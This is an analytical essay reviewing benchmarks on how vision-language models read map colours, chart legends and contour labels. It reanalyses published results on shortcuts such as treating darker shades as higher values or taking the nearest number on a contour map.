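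Seven models were tested on 5,130 of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, with 53.4% on the choropleth maps and 55.2% on the cartograms. Experts scored about 93% on each type of map. On the most basic task, finding the class of a single state, the models averaged 46.9% and people scored 96.9%.

The cartograms remove the outlines that might help a model recognise a state, but keep the two-letter codes and rough positions. GPT-4o scored 43.2% on the choropleth maps and 42.5% on the cartograms. In MAPWise, its score had fallen little on maps with outlines but no labels. Perhaps GPT-4o can find a state from either its outline or its label, but its scores are so low that it may often have failed even with both. InternVL2.5-MPO, an open model, fell further, from 52.2% to 41.7%.

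Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the models also used knowledge about the topics. The models averaged 47.2% on maps of environmental data but 37.6% on maps of crime. However, these averages appear to contain an error. Two of the seven models, Molmo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have the same published scores on the six themes as on the six tasks, to two decimal places and in the same order. For instance, Gemini's 21.85% for crime maps is also its score for finding the range of values in a region.

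The other five models' averages range from 43.3% for housing to 46.6% for the environment. The gap between themes shrinks from almost ten points to about three, which differences in the maps could explain. Even a larger gap would be weak evidence that the models answer from memory, unless the experimenters also changed the data.

### Removing titles and legends

Srivastava and colleagues then made 15 changes to the design of 36 maps and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL, the two best models. The changes affected label size, the legend, the colours and the orientation of the map. Two of them removed the title or the legend. Some changes resized the state labels but none removed them, so MapIQ does not directly test what models do without place names.

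Removing the title is still a reasonable way to test whether a model relies on remembered facts. A model can't use a memorized burglary rate for a state if nothing on the map identifies the topic as burglary, and none of the questions requires the title. Claude's score fell more than Qwen2-VL's, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest this is "perhaps" a sign of greater dependence on internal knowledge.

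The evidence for that is weak. On average across tasks, only seven of the 15 changes lowered Claude's score, which suggests that many of the small differences are noise. Trivial changes also affected the scores. Smaller labels, for example, improved Qwen2-VL's performance on maps with circles by 1.79%. These cosmetic changes could serve as the kind of baseline Yang and colleagues recommend, and the title's effect would have to be clearly larger than theirs. Even then, the test would show only that the topic helped, not which answers came from memory. Identifying those answers would require a map with a false title or altered values.

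Without the legend, Claude improved by 6.98% on choropleth maps, while Qwen2-VL fell by 9.09% on maps with circles. But Srivastava and colleagues had excluded the two tasks that require a legend and edited the prompts to supply missing information, for example that darker shades mean higher classes. A model can compare or rank states with that hint alone. Claude's improvement may therefore come from the hint, and is almost no evidence either way about its geographic knowledge.

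Srivastava and colleagues reversed the colours, so that lighter shades stood for higher classes, but left every name, outline and value in place. This lowered both models' performance more overall than any other change, and Claude's fell even more than Qwen2-VL's.

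## Maps where darker no longer means higher

The fall that Srivastava and colleagues saw when they reversed the colours suggests that models may rank regions by darkness instead of using the legend. This shortcut matches people's expectation that darker means higher.

People tend to expect darker colours to mean larger quantities, which Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020) call the dark-is-more bias in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*. In early studies, people saw coloured maps without legends and reported that darker areas stood for more. This was a reasonable guess, and nothing on the map could prove it wrong. Later experimenters added a legend, which gave every question a right answer, and made lighter colours mean "greater" on half of the trials.

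Sibrel and colleagues asked students which side of a map had more sightings of alien animals on an invented planet, so real-world knowledge couldn't help. The students generally answered faster when darker meant more. Even when the high values formed a compact hotspot, they were faster if the hotspot was dark than if it was light. Soto, Schoenlein and Schloss (2023), in *More of what?*, found the same advantage for dark colours with county public health figures. In all these experiments, breaking the darker-means-more convention mainly slowed people down.

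### The same maps with shuffled colours

Sun and colleagues' results contradicted their expectation that the order of the colours would matter less to models than to people. They had reasoned that models process an image as patches and may need only to tell the colours apart.

The experimenters drew 1,152 maps with four to seven classes, using sequential colour schemes from ColorBrewer, a standard collection for cartographers. Each map had a counterpart with the same regions, values and colours, but with the colours randomly reassigned to the classes. Every map had a legend. The maps showed clippings of 20 to 50 counties or similar districts in the United States, France, Germany and Switzerland, which are much harder to recognise than whole states. The experimenters also generated the patterns in the values, so remembered facts, which complicated the tests with altered names, were unlikely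 to help.

The table below shows how the change affects the five-region map from the start. Sun and colleagues also gave three of their models a version with the whole scheme reversed, which is shown in the last column.

| Region | Class | Sequential | Randomised | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 50 | palest blue | mid blue | dark blue |
| B | 50–99 | light blue | palest blue | mid blue |
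| C | 200 and over | dark blue | light blue | palest blue |
| D | 100–199 | mid blue | dark blue | light blue |
| E | 50–99 | light blue | palest blue | mid blue |

On all three maps, C has the highest value of the regions bordering B, and a reader can find this by using the legend. A reader who just picks B's darkest neighbour answers C on the sequential map, but D on the randomised map and A on the reversed one.

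The shortcut still gives the right answer to some questions on the randomised map. Asked whether A's value is higher than, lower than or equal to D's, a model that judges by darkness would correctly answer "lower", because A is still paler than D after the shuffle. For two regions in different classes, a random shuffle leaves the darker one higher about half the time. The randomised maps therefore mix control items and conflict items, while the reversed maps contain only conflict items for questions about which region is higher.

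### What the shuffle did to accuracy

Each map came with five multiple-choice questions, built from templates that Wei and colleagues had designed. Two models answered the questions without seeing the maps and scored about 28%, the same as guessing, so the wording gave little away. These are some of the overall results with the maps, in percent:

| Reader | Sequential | Randomised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
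| Kimi K2.6 | 78.9 | 65.1 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.7 | 49.2 | 10.5 |
| Average of 21 models | 53.7 | 44.5 | 9.2 |
| People | 95.7 | 91.7 | 4.0 |

The human participants were six students of geographic information science. One scored 89% on the original maps and 76% on the shuffled ones, while the other five averaged 97.0% and 94.8%. The shuffle therefore made little difference to most of these readers, who could still use the legend.

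A small drop is not always a good sign, because a score that is already near chance can't fall much further. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored 29.6% on the sequential maps and 29.7% on the randomised ones, barely above chance on both.

The averages by task show where the losses came from:

| Task | Models, sequential | Models, randomised | People, sequential | People, randomised | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
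| Match a region and its class | 64.1 | 60.2 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 25 |
| Direction and adjacency | 59.3 | 59.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 25 |
| Compare two regions | 49.2 | 36.7 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 33 |
| Find the highest or lowest region | 58.4 | 33.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 25–33 |
| Clusters, trends and rings | 37.3 | 33.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 25–50 |

Guessing would score 33.3% on comparison questions, which have three options, and the models averaged only about three points more on the randomised maps. The chance level for ranking questions is less certain, because Sun and colleagues calculate it as if all of them had four options, but Wei and colleagues describe some with three. The models' ranking score fell from 58.4% on the sequential maps to 33.8% on the randomised maps, which is at most nine points above guessing.

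Direction and adjacency questions serve as a control because they use the same maps, region labels and boundaries, but a model can answer them without knowing any values. If the shuffled colours had made the labels or boundaries harder to see, accuracy on these questions should have fallen too, but it changed by a tenth of a point. The shuffle must have affected how the models got values from colours or ranked them, not their general ability to read the map.

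This control doesn't rule out that an irregular legend is harder to use. People presumably used the legend, and they still lost ten points on comparison. But the models lost almost 25 points on ranking, compared with five for people.

### Models that can use the legend but don't rank with it

Results on the first task are evidence against the simple explanation that the models can't read the legend. Half of the task's question types ask for a region's class, and the other half ask which region has a given class. Darkness alone helps little with either on a randomised map, yet the models' average fell by only four points. Kimi K2.6 scored 88.6% on the sequential maps and 88.1% on the randomised ones, while its ranking accuracy fell from 86.6% to 49.3%.

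Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 80.3% on the matching task with randomised colours but 35.3% on the comparison task. Corrected for guessing among four options, the matching score suggests it could match a region to its class about 74% of the time. If it matched each of two regions separately, it would get both right about 54% of the time (0.74 × 0.74), and lucky guesses on the rest would bring its comparison score to nearly 70%.

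This estimate is rough, because the two kinds of matching question may differ in difficulty and the model can also make mistakes when comparing two classes. But the shortfall is large. Qwen3.5-9B could often match a colour to its legend entry when asked to, but when asked which of two regions was higher, it mostly failed to make the match or to use it.

### Reversed colours

A model could lose accuracy on the randomised maps either because the disordered legend confuses it or because it relies on darkness. The reversed maps distinguish these explanations better. Their colours still form a smooth scale, but lighter means higher, so a model that relies on darkness should score well below chance.

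Sun and colleagues tested three open models this way. On comparison questions, where guessing scores 33.3%, they had these results, in percent:

| Model | Sequential | Randomised | Reversed | Midpoint of sequential and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.0 | 33.2 | 17.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.7 | 35.3 | 16.7 | 38.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 55.9 | 37.9 | 25.7 | 40.8 |

All three models fell below chance when the colours were reversed, and their ranking scores were also lowest on the reversed maps. Always choosing the same option can't explain this, since it would score about the same on all three versions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models have partly learned a rule that darker means more, and that reversed colours mislead them.

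The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, shows how much of the drop on randomised maps this rule could explain. If a model relies only on darkness, a random shuffle should turn about half of the comparisons between different classes into conflict items. Its score on the randomised maps should then be about halfway between its scores on the sequential and reversed maps. The actual scores are one to three points below that midpoint. So the direction of the colours accounts for most of the drop in these three models, and the disorder of the shuffled legend adds little.

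The models may still have used the legend sometimes, because a model that used it for some questions and darkness for the rest would also score about halfway. Qwen3.5-9B's results give firmer evidence of how often the colours' direction mattered. Its score fell from 59.7% to 16.7% when only the direction changed, so at least 43 of every 100 comparisons must have gone from right to wrong.

Sun and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models gave, so their results don't establish how often any model used the shortcut of treating darker as higher. A model that missed a comparison question may have picked the darker region or answered "equal", and one that missed a ranking question may have picked the darkest region or any other wrong option. The results do establish that the models depend on the darker-is-higher convention, and the scores below chance are strong evidence that three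 of them answered wrongly because they followed it.

In *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) labelled one wrong option in each question as the answer that a misleading chart invites. On charts whose scales ran in an unconventional direction, 66.9% of the answers from 16 models were the misleading option, 24.5% were right and 8.6% were wrong in some other way. Random guessing would have picked the misleading option about a quarter of the time. These figures combine maps with other types of chart and come from older models such as GPT-4o. Across all kinds of misleading design, models chose the misleading option most often on choropleth maps.

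### Other changes to the colours

The choice of hue mattered much less than the order. Across Sun and colleagues' 18 colour schemes, the models' average ranged from 51.2% with purples to 55.5% with a yellow-to-green scheme, and no two schemes differed significantly. This is consistent with a model relying on lightness, but also with one using the legend properly, because both methods can work in any hue.

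A separate set of 3,456 maps varied the contrast by multiplying the differences in lightness between classes by 1.5 or halving them, without otherwise changing the colours. Average accuracy was 55.3% with standard contrast, 55.8% with high contrast and 53.3% with low contrast. With low contrast, accuracy fell by four points on matching regions to classes and by 4.5 on ranking. Similar colours are harder both to match to a legend and to rank by darkness, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

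The models do make good use of colour. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colours on some maps with numbers printed inside the regions, the scores of three open models fell from 80.1% to 55.9% on matching regions to classes, and from 76.1% to 59.7% on ranking. This also changed the task, since the models now had to read the digits and link each number to its region.

To avoid that problem, Sun and colleagues kept the coloured maps and added a text list of every region's value and class. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.6% on ranking and from 55.5% to 67.0% on comparison. Reading values from colours was therefore one source of error even on conventional maps. The models still got a third of the comparisons wrong with the values written out, so there were other sources too.

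### What fine-tuning changed

Sun and colleagues also trained three models on the task to see whether this would remove their dependence on colour order. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training set had 4,608 new maps and 23,040 questions, with the same mix of sequential and randomised colours as the test.

Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 68.6% to 93.2% on sequential maps and from 53.6% to 69.5% on randomised ones. Its low scores before training therefore did not reflect a fixed limit of the model.

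The gap between the two kinds of map remained. For GLM-4.6V-Flash it barely changed, from 12.4 to 11.8 points, and for InternVL3.5-8B it grew from 12.8 to 21.5. Sun and colleagues report a gap of 13.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B, but the accuracies they give differ by 23.7 points. If the accuracies are right, its gap also grew, from 15.0 to 23.7 points.

They interpret the remaining gap as a sign that colour order is a fairly stable assumption in the models. The gap could also come from the training set. Half of its maps followed the convention, so judging by darkness still worked on those maps, and the models had only a partial incentive to stop doing it. A better test of whether models can learn to prioritise the legend would be to train them on maps where darkness is unrelated to value, then test them on reversed maps.

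### A convention or a shortcut?

Sun and colleagues see models that rely on darkness as using the normal organisation of a choropleth map "similar to human readers", rather than as failing to read maps. They advise mapmakers who expect AI readers to keep the conventional order. Their view is reasonable because the convention lets readers see the pattern without checking each region against the legend. A reader who ignored it would be slower and no more accurate on most published maps.

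On a stricter view, the convention that darker means higher is only a default, and a visible legend overrides it. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) apply this standard in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*. They draw the same data twice, once faithfully and once misleadingly, and hold that a robust model should ideally give the same answer both times. The convention isn't universal either. Viridis, the default colour scheme in the plotting library Matplotlib, runs from dark purple for low values to bright yellow for high ones, so a model that treats dark as high would read a Viridis map backwards.

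People are slower, and sometimes less accurate, when a legend contradicts their expectation that darker means greater. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) showed participants a grid of coloured cells with a legend and asked which side had greater values. With unlimited time, participants took about 0.17 seconds longer when lighter meant greater, on responses that averaged around two seconds. The reversed legend did not significantly increase errors among participants who had nothing else to do, but it did among those who also had to monitor phone messages. When the researchers limited everyone to 1.75 seconds, the reversed legend increased errors in both groups.

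The untimed experiment may overstate how well people did, because Kim and colleagues excluded 28 of the 195 participants for getting fewer than 50 of 80 trials right. Darker meant greater on exactly half of the trials, so anyone who ignored the legend and always chose the darker side would have scored 40 and been excluded. Some of the 28 may have done this. The result describes people who were trying to use the legend, as most of the participants were.

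This evidence suggests that people and models both tend to read darker as higher, but differ when the legend reverses that order. Attentive people mostly correct for the reversal, taking slightly longer, while the three models tested on reversed maps mostly did not. Ranking by darkness follows a legitimate convention, but it is still a shortcut in this test because it skips the legend. Nobody has yet published human scores on Sun and colleagues' reversed maps, so the comparison is indirect.

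A limit on answer length may also have affected the models much as time pressure affected the hurried participants. Sun and colleagues limited the open models' answers to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which is enough to name an option but leaves little room to write down each region's colour, find it in the legend and compare the classes. This limit applied to all three models in the reversed test. Sun and colleagues don't state how much reasoning they allowed the models they accessed through companies' own services, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5.

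There is some evidence that misleading colours do less harm when a model first writes out the map's data and colour coding. Mahbub and colleagues tested models on 100 pairs of choropleth maps, each pairing a faithful map with a misleading version whose colours were disordered, rainbow or too similar. Models answered on a seven-point scale. On average, GPT-4o's answers were 0.41 points further from the truth on the misleading maps than on the faithful ones, and Qwen3-VL-32B's were 0.16 points further. When the models first wrote out the data and colour coding in a structured form, then answered using both that description and the image, the differences were −0.07 and −0.02, so the misleading colours no longer made answers less accurate on average.

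These averages combine three kinds of bad colour scheme, none of which is a clean reversal, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that models can match a region to its class when asked. If models answered the reversed maps in the same two steps and their comparison scores recovered, that would mean they had made errors because they skipped the legend, not because they couldn't use it.

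## Legends that are reordered, swapped or hidden

Sun and colleagues shuffled or reversed the colours in both the map and its legend. Editing only the legend tests more directly whether a model uses it, because the rest of the picture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues built LegendBench (September 2026) around such edits. It covers line, scatter, radar, area, pie and bar charts as well as heatmaps, but no maps. Its 26,689 test items come from 900 base images, each with several edited versions and questions.

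### Three kinds of edit

One of the benchmark's example questions is "What is the value of 'Finance' in 2015?" Suppose it refers to a line chart that ends in 2015, when the blue line is at 40, the red line at 25 and the green line at 10. In the legend, blue is Finance, red is Health and green is Transport, so the answer is 40.

| Edit to the legend | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Change how it looks | List Finance last, or move the legend below the plot | Still 40 |
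| Change which label has which colour | Give red to Finance and blue to Health | 25 |
| Hide it | Cover the whole legend | Decline to answer |

Reordering and swapping the legend reveal opposite faults. A model that ignores the legend can easily give the same answer after a reordering, so an unchanged answer alone is not evidence that it used the legend. It will usually fail after a swap, because the swap changes the correct answer. A model that is overly sensitive to any change in the picture will fail after a reordering, even though the correct answer stays the same.

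Some questions identify a series by its colour instead of its label, such as a question about the highest point of the red line. If a swap turns that line blue, the benchmark rewrites the question to ask about the blue line, so that it still concerns the same series and is about as hard as before.

### Consistency, responsiveness and chain accuracy

Consistency is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both before and after an edit that keeps the label–colour pairs the same. A model that answers 38 both times gets no credit if the correct answer is 40. Responsiveness is the share of cases in which the model changes its answer to the new correct one, here from 40 to 25, after an edit that changes the pairs.

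Chain accuracy measures whether the model can also do the steps that lead to an answer. For the Finance question, the model answers separate questions about Finance's colour in the legend, which line in the plot has that colour, and that line's value in 2015. It gets credit for the chain only if all three answers are correct. Questions that also need a comparison or a calculation have a further step. The model answers each question without seeing its earlier answers.

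These are the results for five of the 12 models, in percent:

| Model | Single questions | Full chains | Consistency | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.8 | 52.4 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6 | 29.2 | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.1 | 25.6 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.2 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 14.2 | 47.9 | 46.0 |

GPT-5.6-sol handled both kinds of edit about equally well, but GPT-4.1-mini did not. It was about as consistent as Qwen3.5-27B but only about half as responsive. Many of its answers were therefore right only while the labels kept their colours, as one would expect of a model that often answers without checking the legend.

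The two kinds of edit may also differ in difficulty, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One of the edits that leave the pairs alone prints the values on the chart, which can make a question easier, and one of the edits that change the pairs uses similar colours, which can make it harder. The other models faced the same edits, though, and Qwen3-8B scored 15 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini on responsiveness despite answering fewer single questions correctly. The published scores don't include how often GPT-4.1-mini's wrong answer after a swap was the old right answer, which would be the most direct evidence.

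The 80.7% consistency score for ChartMLLM, a model specialised in charts, is hard to believe because the model answered only 9.1% of single questions correctly. Every other model's consistency is slightly below its single-question accuracy, as expected if both answers in a pair must be right. ChartMLLM's score may include answers that stayed the same but were wrong.

### What a failed chain means

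Zhang and colleagues take the gap between accuracy on single questions and on full chains as a sign that models can reach right answers without completing the steps behind them. However, much of the gap is expected because a model completes a chain only if it answers every question correctly. If GPT-5.6-sol had an 83.8% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were independent, it would complete 59% of three-question chains and 49% of four-question chains. It actually completed 52.4% of chains, which is in that range.

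It is better to compare chain completion with accuracy on the last question in the chain. GPT-5.6-sol answered 74.2% of the reasoning questions correctly but completed 52.4% of the chains. If both figures cover the same final questions, it failed an earlier step in about three out of ten cases where its final answer was right. For GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 50.4% on reasoning, the share is nearly six in ten. These are rough estimates, and some of these cases may not be shortcuts, because a model can also guess the final answer or misread the wording of an earlier question.

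Most of the general-purpose models read the legend fairly well but lost accuracy when they had to use it in the plot. Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.2% on reading the legend and 69.0% on matching its entries to the right marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched entries to marks correctly in 75.2% of cases but got the value right in only 47.6%. The four models specialised in charts scored only 15% to 17% on reading the legend.

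### Simple charts with swapped legends

Much smaller models can follow a swapped legend when the chart is simple. For *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) drew 500 plain bar charts with one to three coloured series and made-up words as labels, so that real-world knowledge could not help. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B to read the exact value of one bar, then swapped legend entries so that the right answer changed. Both models read the value correctly before and after the swap in about 95% of cases. Swapping the legend entries of other series almost never affected whether their answers were right.

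InternVL3.5-8B is also one of the three models that Sun and colleagues tested on maps with reversed colours, where it did worse than guessing on comparisons. The most important difference between the two tasks may be that the reversed maps break a strong convention that darker means higher, while nobody expects a made-up word on a bar chart to have a particular colour. The bar chart question also asks for one value, which makes it more like matching one region to its class than comparing two. The bar chart result therefore shows that the model can use legends, but it may still skip them when a familiar cue is available.

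### The order of the legend

Chart designers often list legend entries in the same order as the lines at the chart's right-hand edge, so the top name belongs to the top line. This makes the chart easier to read, but it also lets a model answer a question about a line's rank from the legend alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B for this shortcut by rotating the legend. For a chart with a given number of labels, they drew the same number of versions, so that every label appeared once in every position. The data, the lines, their colours, the location of the legend and the questions stayed the same. On the example chart, the lines for Finance, Health and Transport end in that order from top to bottom, so Health is always second:

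| Legend, from top to bottom | Answer from the legend position of Health | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, Health, Transport | Second | Second |
| Transport, Finance, Health | Third | Second |
| Health, Transport, Finance | First | Second |

The first version is a control item and the other two are conflict items. Across all the charts, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 58% of the control items, where the label's position in the legend matched the rank, and on 30% of the conflict items, where it didn't. On 36% of the conflict items, it gave the answer that matched the label's position, which was more often than it gave the right answer.

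The 36% is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop from 58% to 30%. A chart is harder to read when its legend is in a different order, and people also tend to take longer and look back and forth more often. This added difficulty could explain the drop, but not why the wrong answers match the label's position in the legend.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of labels, which the account of the experiment omits. The model answered with the legend position 36% of the time and gave some other wrong answer 34% of the time. On a chart with three labels, only two ranks are wrong, so this split would show no preference for the legend position. With six labels, the other wrong answers would be spread over four ranks, and the legend position would be about four times as common as each of them on average.

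For 16% of the labels, the model's answer followed the legend position in every version of the chart, changing each time the legend order changed. A model that always answered "second" would match the position in only one version. Even if the charts had only three labels, a model that followed the position at the average rates, but independently in each version, would have done so in all three versions only about 7.5% of the time (0.58 × 0.36 × 0.36). With more labels, the rate would be lower. Some labels may have been easier to get wrong than others, which would raise the expected rate, but 16% is about twice 7.5%, which points to a real dependence on legend order.

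The two accuracies also give an estimate of how often the model used the shortcut. If it reported the legend position on some share of the questions and was unaffected by the position on the rest, the first group would all be right on control items and all wrong on conflict items. That share would therefore equal the difference between the two accuracies, or 28%. The remaining eight points of the 36% would be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the legend, about as many as chance would produce with six labels.

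Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers match the legend's order to the order of the data unless there is a reason not to, because this helps both people and models. However, testing a model only on charts that follow this advice would not reveal the shortcut.

### When part of the legend is missing

When the legend is hidden, a chart doesn't show which line is Finance, so a model should decline to answer. LegendBench measures this with abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and abstention precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. GPT-5.6-sol had a recall of 95.3% and a precision of 99.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same recall, but more than a third of its refusals were on questions it could have answered. GPT-4.1-mini declined only 4.1% of the unanswerable questions. Together with its low responsiveness, this suggests that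 it often answers as if the legend didn't matter.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues hid different parts of the legend and left everything else unchanged. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, where the target is the series in the question:

| What the legend still shows | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 94% |
| Only the target | 2% | 33% |
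| Everything except the target | 2% | 5% |
| One series other than the target | 11% | 98% |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. If a chart has three lines and the legend names two of them, it is reasonable to answer a question about the third, because a reader can identify it by elimination. The scoring keeps the original answer whenever the visible entries are enough to infer it, but it is unclear whether elimination counts. The very low precision means that 19 out of 20 refusals were on questions the benchmark treated as answerable.

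The first row doesn't have this problem. With no legend, the model still answered 82% of the questions that it should have declined. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is judging whether partial evidence is enough, but this result suggests a more basic difficulty. It is also surprising because the same model declined 77.3% of unanswerable questions in the main benchmark. The two tests use different charts and questions, and users can't depend on a recall that varies this much with the test.

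Models have similar trouble outside charts. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions about scenes with a hidden object or a misleading viewpoint. No model scored above 55% on both precision and recall in either condition.

### Textures

Zhang and colleagues also drew the same charts with different ways of telling the series apart. On bar, area and pie charts, Qwen3.5-27B had these scores:

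| What distinguishes the series | Reading the legend | Using it in the plot | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Texture | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Colour and texture | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

When the legend used textures such as dots and crosshatching, the model could usually read it but matched its entries to the plot only half the time. A pattern shows only a few dots or lines in a small legend box and can look quite different across a large area. GPT-4o had similarly lost accuracy on the hatched choropleth maps in MAPWise.

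The model's score for using the legend fell from 0.80 to 0.72 when texture was added to colour, even though a reader should be able to ignore the pattern and use the colour. Mapmakers often lay hatching over colours, for example to mark areas where the data are uncertain, so the same problem could arise on otherwise conventional maps.

In all three rows, reasoning scores were higher than legend-use scores. With texture, the model got 70% of the reasoning questions right but used the legend correctly only half the time. This is another sign that some right answers didn't depend on the legend.

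### Training on the weakest step

To see whether training could repair these faults, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in two ways with the same amount of training. One version learned from a random sample of LegendBench items and the other from items that targeted the model's weakest skills, mainly binding and reading values. They then tested both on new LegendBench items and on ChartQA, an older set of questions about real charts. The scores are in percent:

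| Training | Single questions | Full chains | Binding | Reading values | Reasoning | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 14.2 | 52.9 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 83.8 |
| Random items | 64.5 | 21.7 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 82.7 |
| Weakest skills | 67.7 | 24.6 | 69.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 84.3 |

Targeted training raised binding by 16 points, about twice as much as random training did, but random training improved reasoning more. The benefit beyond LegendBench is less certain. Targeted training raised the ChartQA score by only half a point, too small a gain to be strong evidence. Even the better of the two trained models completed only a quarter of the chains.

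The comparison covers accuracy but not consistency or responsiveness, so it doesn't show whether the model came to rely less on shortcuts. Caution is warranted because Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned models became much more accurate on maps but still depended on the order of the colours.

### From charts to choropleth maps

All the LegendBench results are about charts. The chart most like a choropleth map is the heatmap, a grid of cells coloured by value, which has a colour bar instead of a list of names. To read a heatmap, a model has to find the right cell and match its colour to a point on the bar. Reading a choropleth map with a continuous legend takes the same two steps, with regions instead of cells. But the headline scores combine heatmaps with all the other charts, and the legend-order test covers named series.

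Other work suggests that models also read the numbers on a colour scale more accurately than they match colours to it. *ThermEval* (2026) asked 12 models for the highest and lowest temperatures printed on the colour bars of thermal images, which requires only reading two numbers, and eight of them were right about 95% of the time or more. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) found that models misread colours particularly on gradients and stepped scales, such as those of choropleth maps, and so took the wrong value.

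The legend-order shortcut may work differently on maps. The entries in a choropleth legend are ranges of numbers, so a model can rank "200 and over" above "100–199" from the text alone, wherever they appear. Rotating the legend would be an easy way to test whether models do this or rely on position. Srivastava and colleagues changed the size, font, orientation and placement of the legends on their maps, and found that changing the font size alone lowered Qwen2-VL's scores. They did not reassign the legend's colours while leaving the map's colours unchanged.

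Exchanging the labels for dark blue and mid blue in the legend of the five-region map would be equivalent to LegendBench's swap. It would put D in the class "200 and over" and C in "100–199" without changing the map itself. B's highest-valued neighbour would then be D, but a model that picks the darkest neighbour would still answer C.

Without a legend, a reader can't tell which line on a chart is Finance, but a reader of a choropleth map can still assume that darker means higher and will usually be right. A model asked for a region's value on a map with no legend should clearly decline to give one. If the question is which region is highest, a good answer might name the darkest one and mention the assumption.

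LegendBench also treats a label printed next to a line as a kind of legend. On most charts the label nearest a line is the right one, but on the contour maps that Kawakatsu and colleagues use, it can belong to another line.

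## Contour maps where the nearest number belongs to another line

A contour line joins points of equal value, which on a topographic map is height. USGS's *US Topo*, a guide to the symbols on US Geological Survey maps, explains that only the heavier lines, called index contours, carry a printed height. To find the height of a hillside, a reader has to follow a line to its number, and another line's number may well be closer. Elder, in *Advanced guide to reading contours and relief*, written for Britain's Ordnance Survey, warns walkers that in crowded areas the numbers can be a long way from the feature they want to read.

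Kawakatsu and colleagues built TerraArt (November 2026) to find out whether models use the number on the right line or just the closest one.

### Two rings around a point

One of the test plots can be sketched as a point A inside two long ovals, one within the other, with A near the left end of both. The inner oval is A's own ring and has the value 12, while the outer oval is the neighbouring ring and has the value 10. The question is whether the value at A is higher or lower than most of the values close by. Values rise from the outer ring to the inner one, so A is on a peak and the answer is "higher".

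In the control item, 12 is on the left end of the inner oval, close to A, and 10 is on the right end of the outer oval. In the conflict item, 10 is on the left end of the outer oval and 12 is on the right end of the inner one. The lines are the same in both items, and each number stays on its own line. In the real plots, whose rings are less regular, the near number was 46 to 55 pixels from A and the far one was at least 122 pixels away.

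A model that uses the nearest number as the value of A's ring gets the control item right. On the conflict item, it assigns 10 to the inner ring and 12 to the outer one, so values appear to fall towards A and it answers "lower".

Each plot also has a partner with the same lines, in which every value f becomes C − f for some constant C. If C is 40, the rings change from 12 and 10 to 28 and 30, and the peak becomes a pit:

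| Item | A's own ring | Neighbouring ring | Number near A | Right answer | Answer from the nearest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, control | 12 | 10 | 12 | Higher | Higher |
| Peak, conflict | 12 | 10 | 10 | Higher | Lower |
| Pit, control | 28 | 30 | 28 | Lower | Lower |
| Pit, conflict | 28 | 30 | 30 | Lower | Higher |

Because of the partners, a model that always answers "higher" scores exactly 50% in both conditions. The partners also make the printed values necessary, since the lines look the same around a peak and a pit. Real maps often give other clues, which TerraArt's plots lack. USGS's *7.5-Minute OnDemand Topo Cartographic Specifications* mark hollows with small hashes pointing to lower ground, and Elder notes that the tops of the numbers on Ordnance Survey maps point uphill.

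### Below one half

There were 70 pairs of plots, which gives 140 questions in each condition. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Control | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82 | 21 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 73 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70 | 21 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | 66 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes Sol as close to the company's top model, GPT-6 Astra, on coding, computer use and professional work, and Luna as a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. The test did not include Astra. Kawakatsu and colleagues added the two Claude runs after seeing the other results, but used the same plots and questions.

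Two of the authors answered a sample of TerraArt items without knowing the right answers. They got 107 of 108 correct, including all 54 answers on conflict items. Two people who helped write the test don't represent map readers in general, but their answers show that the conflict items are readable.

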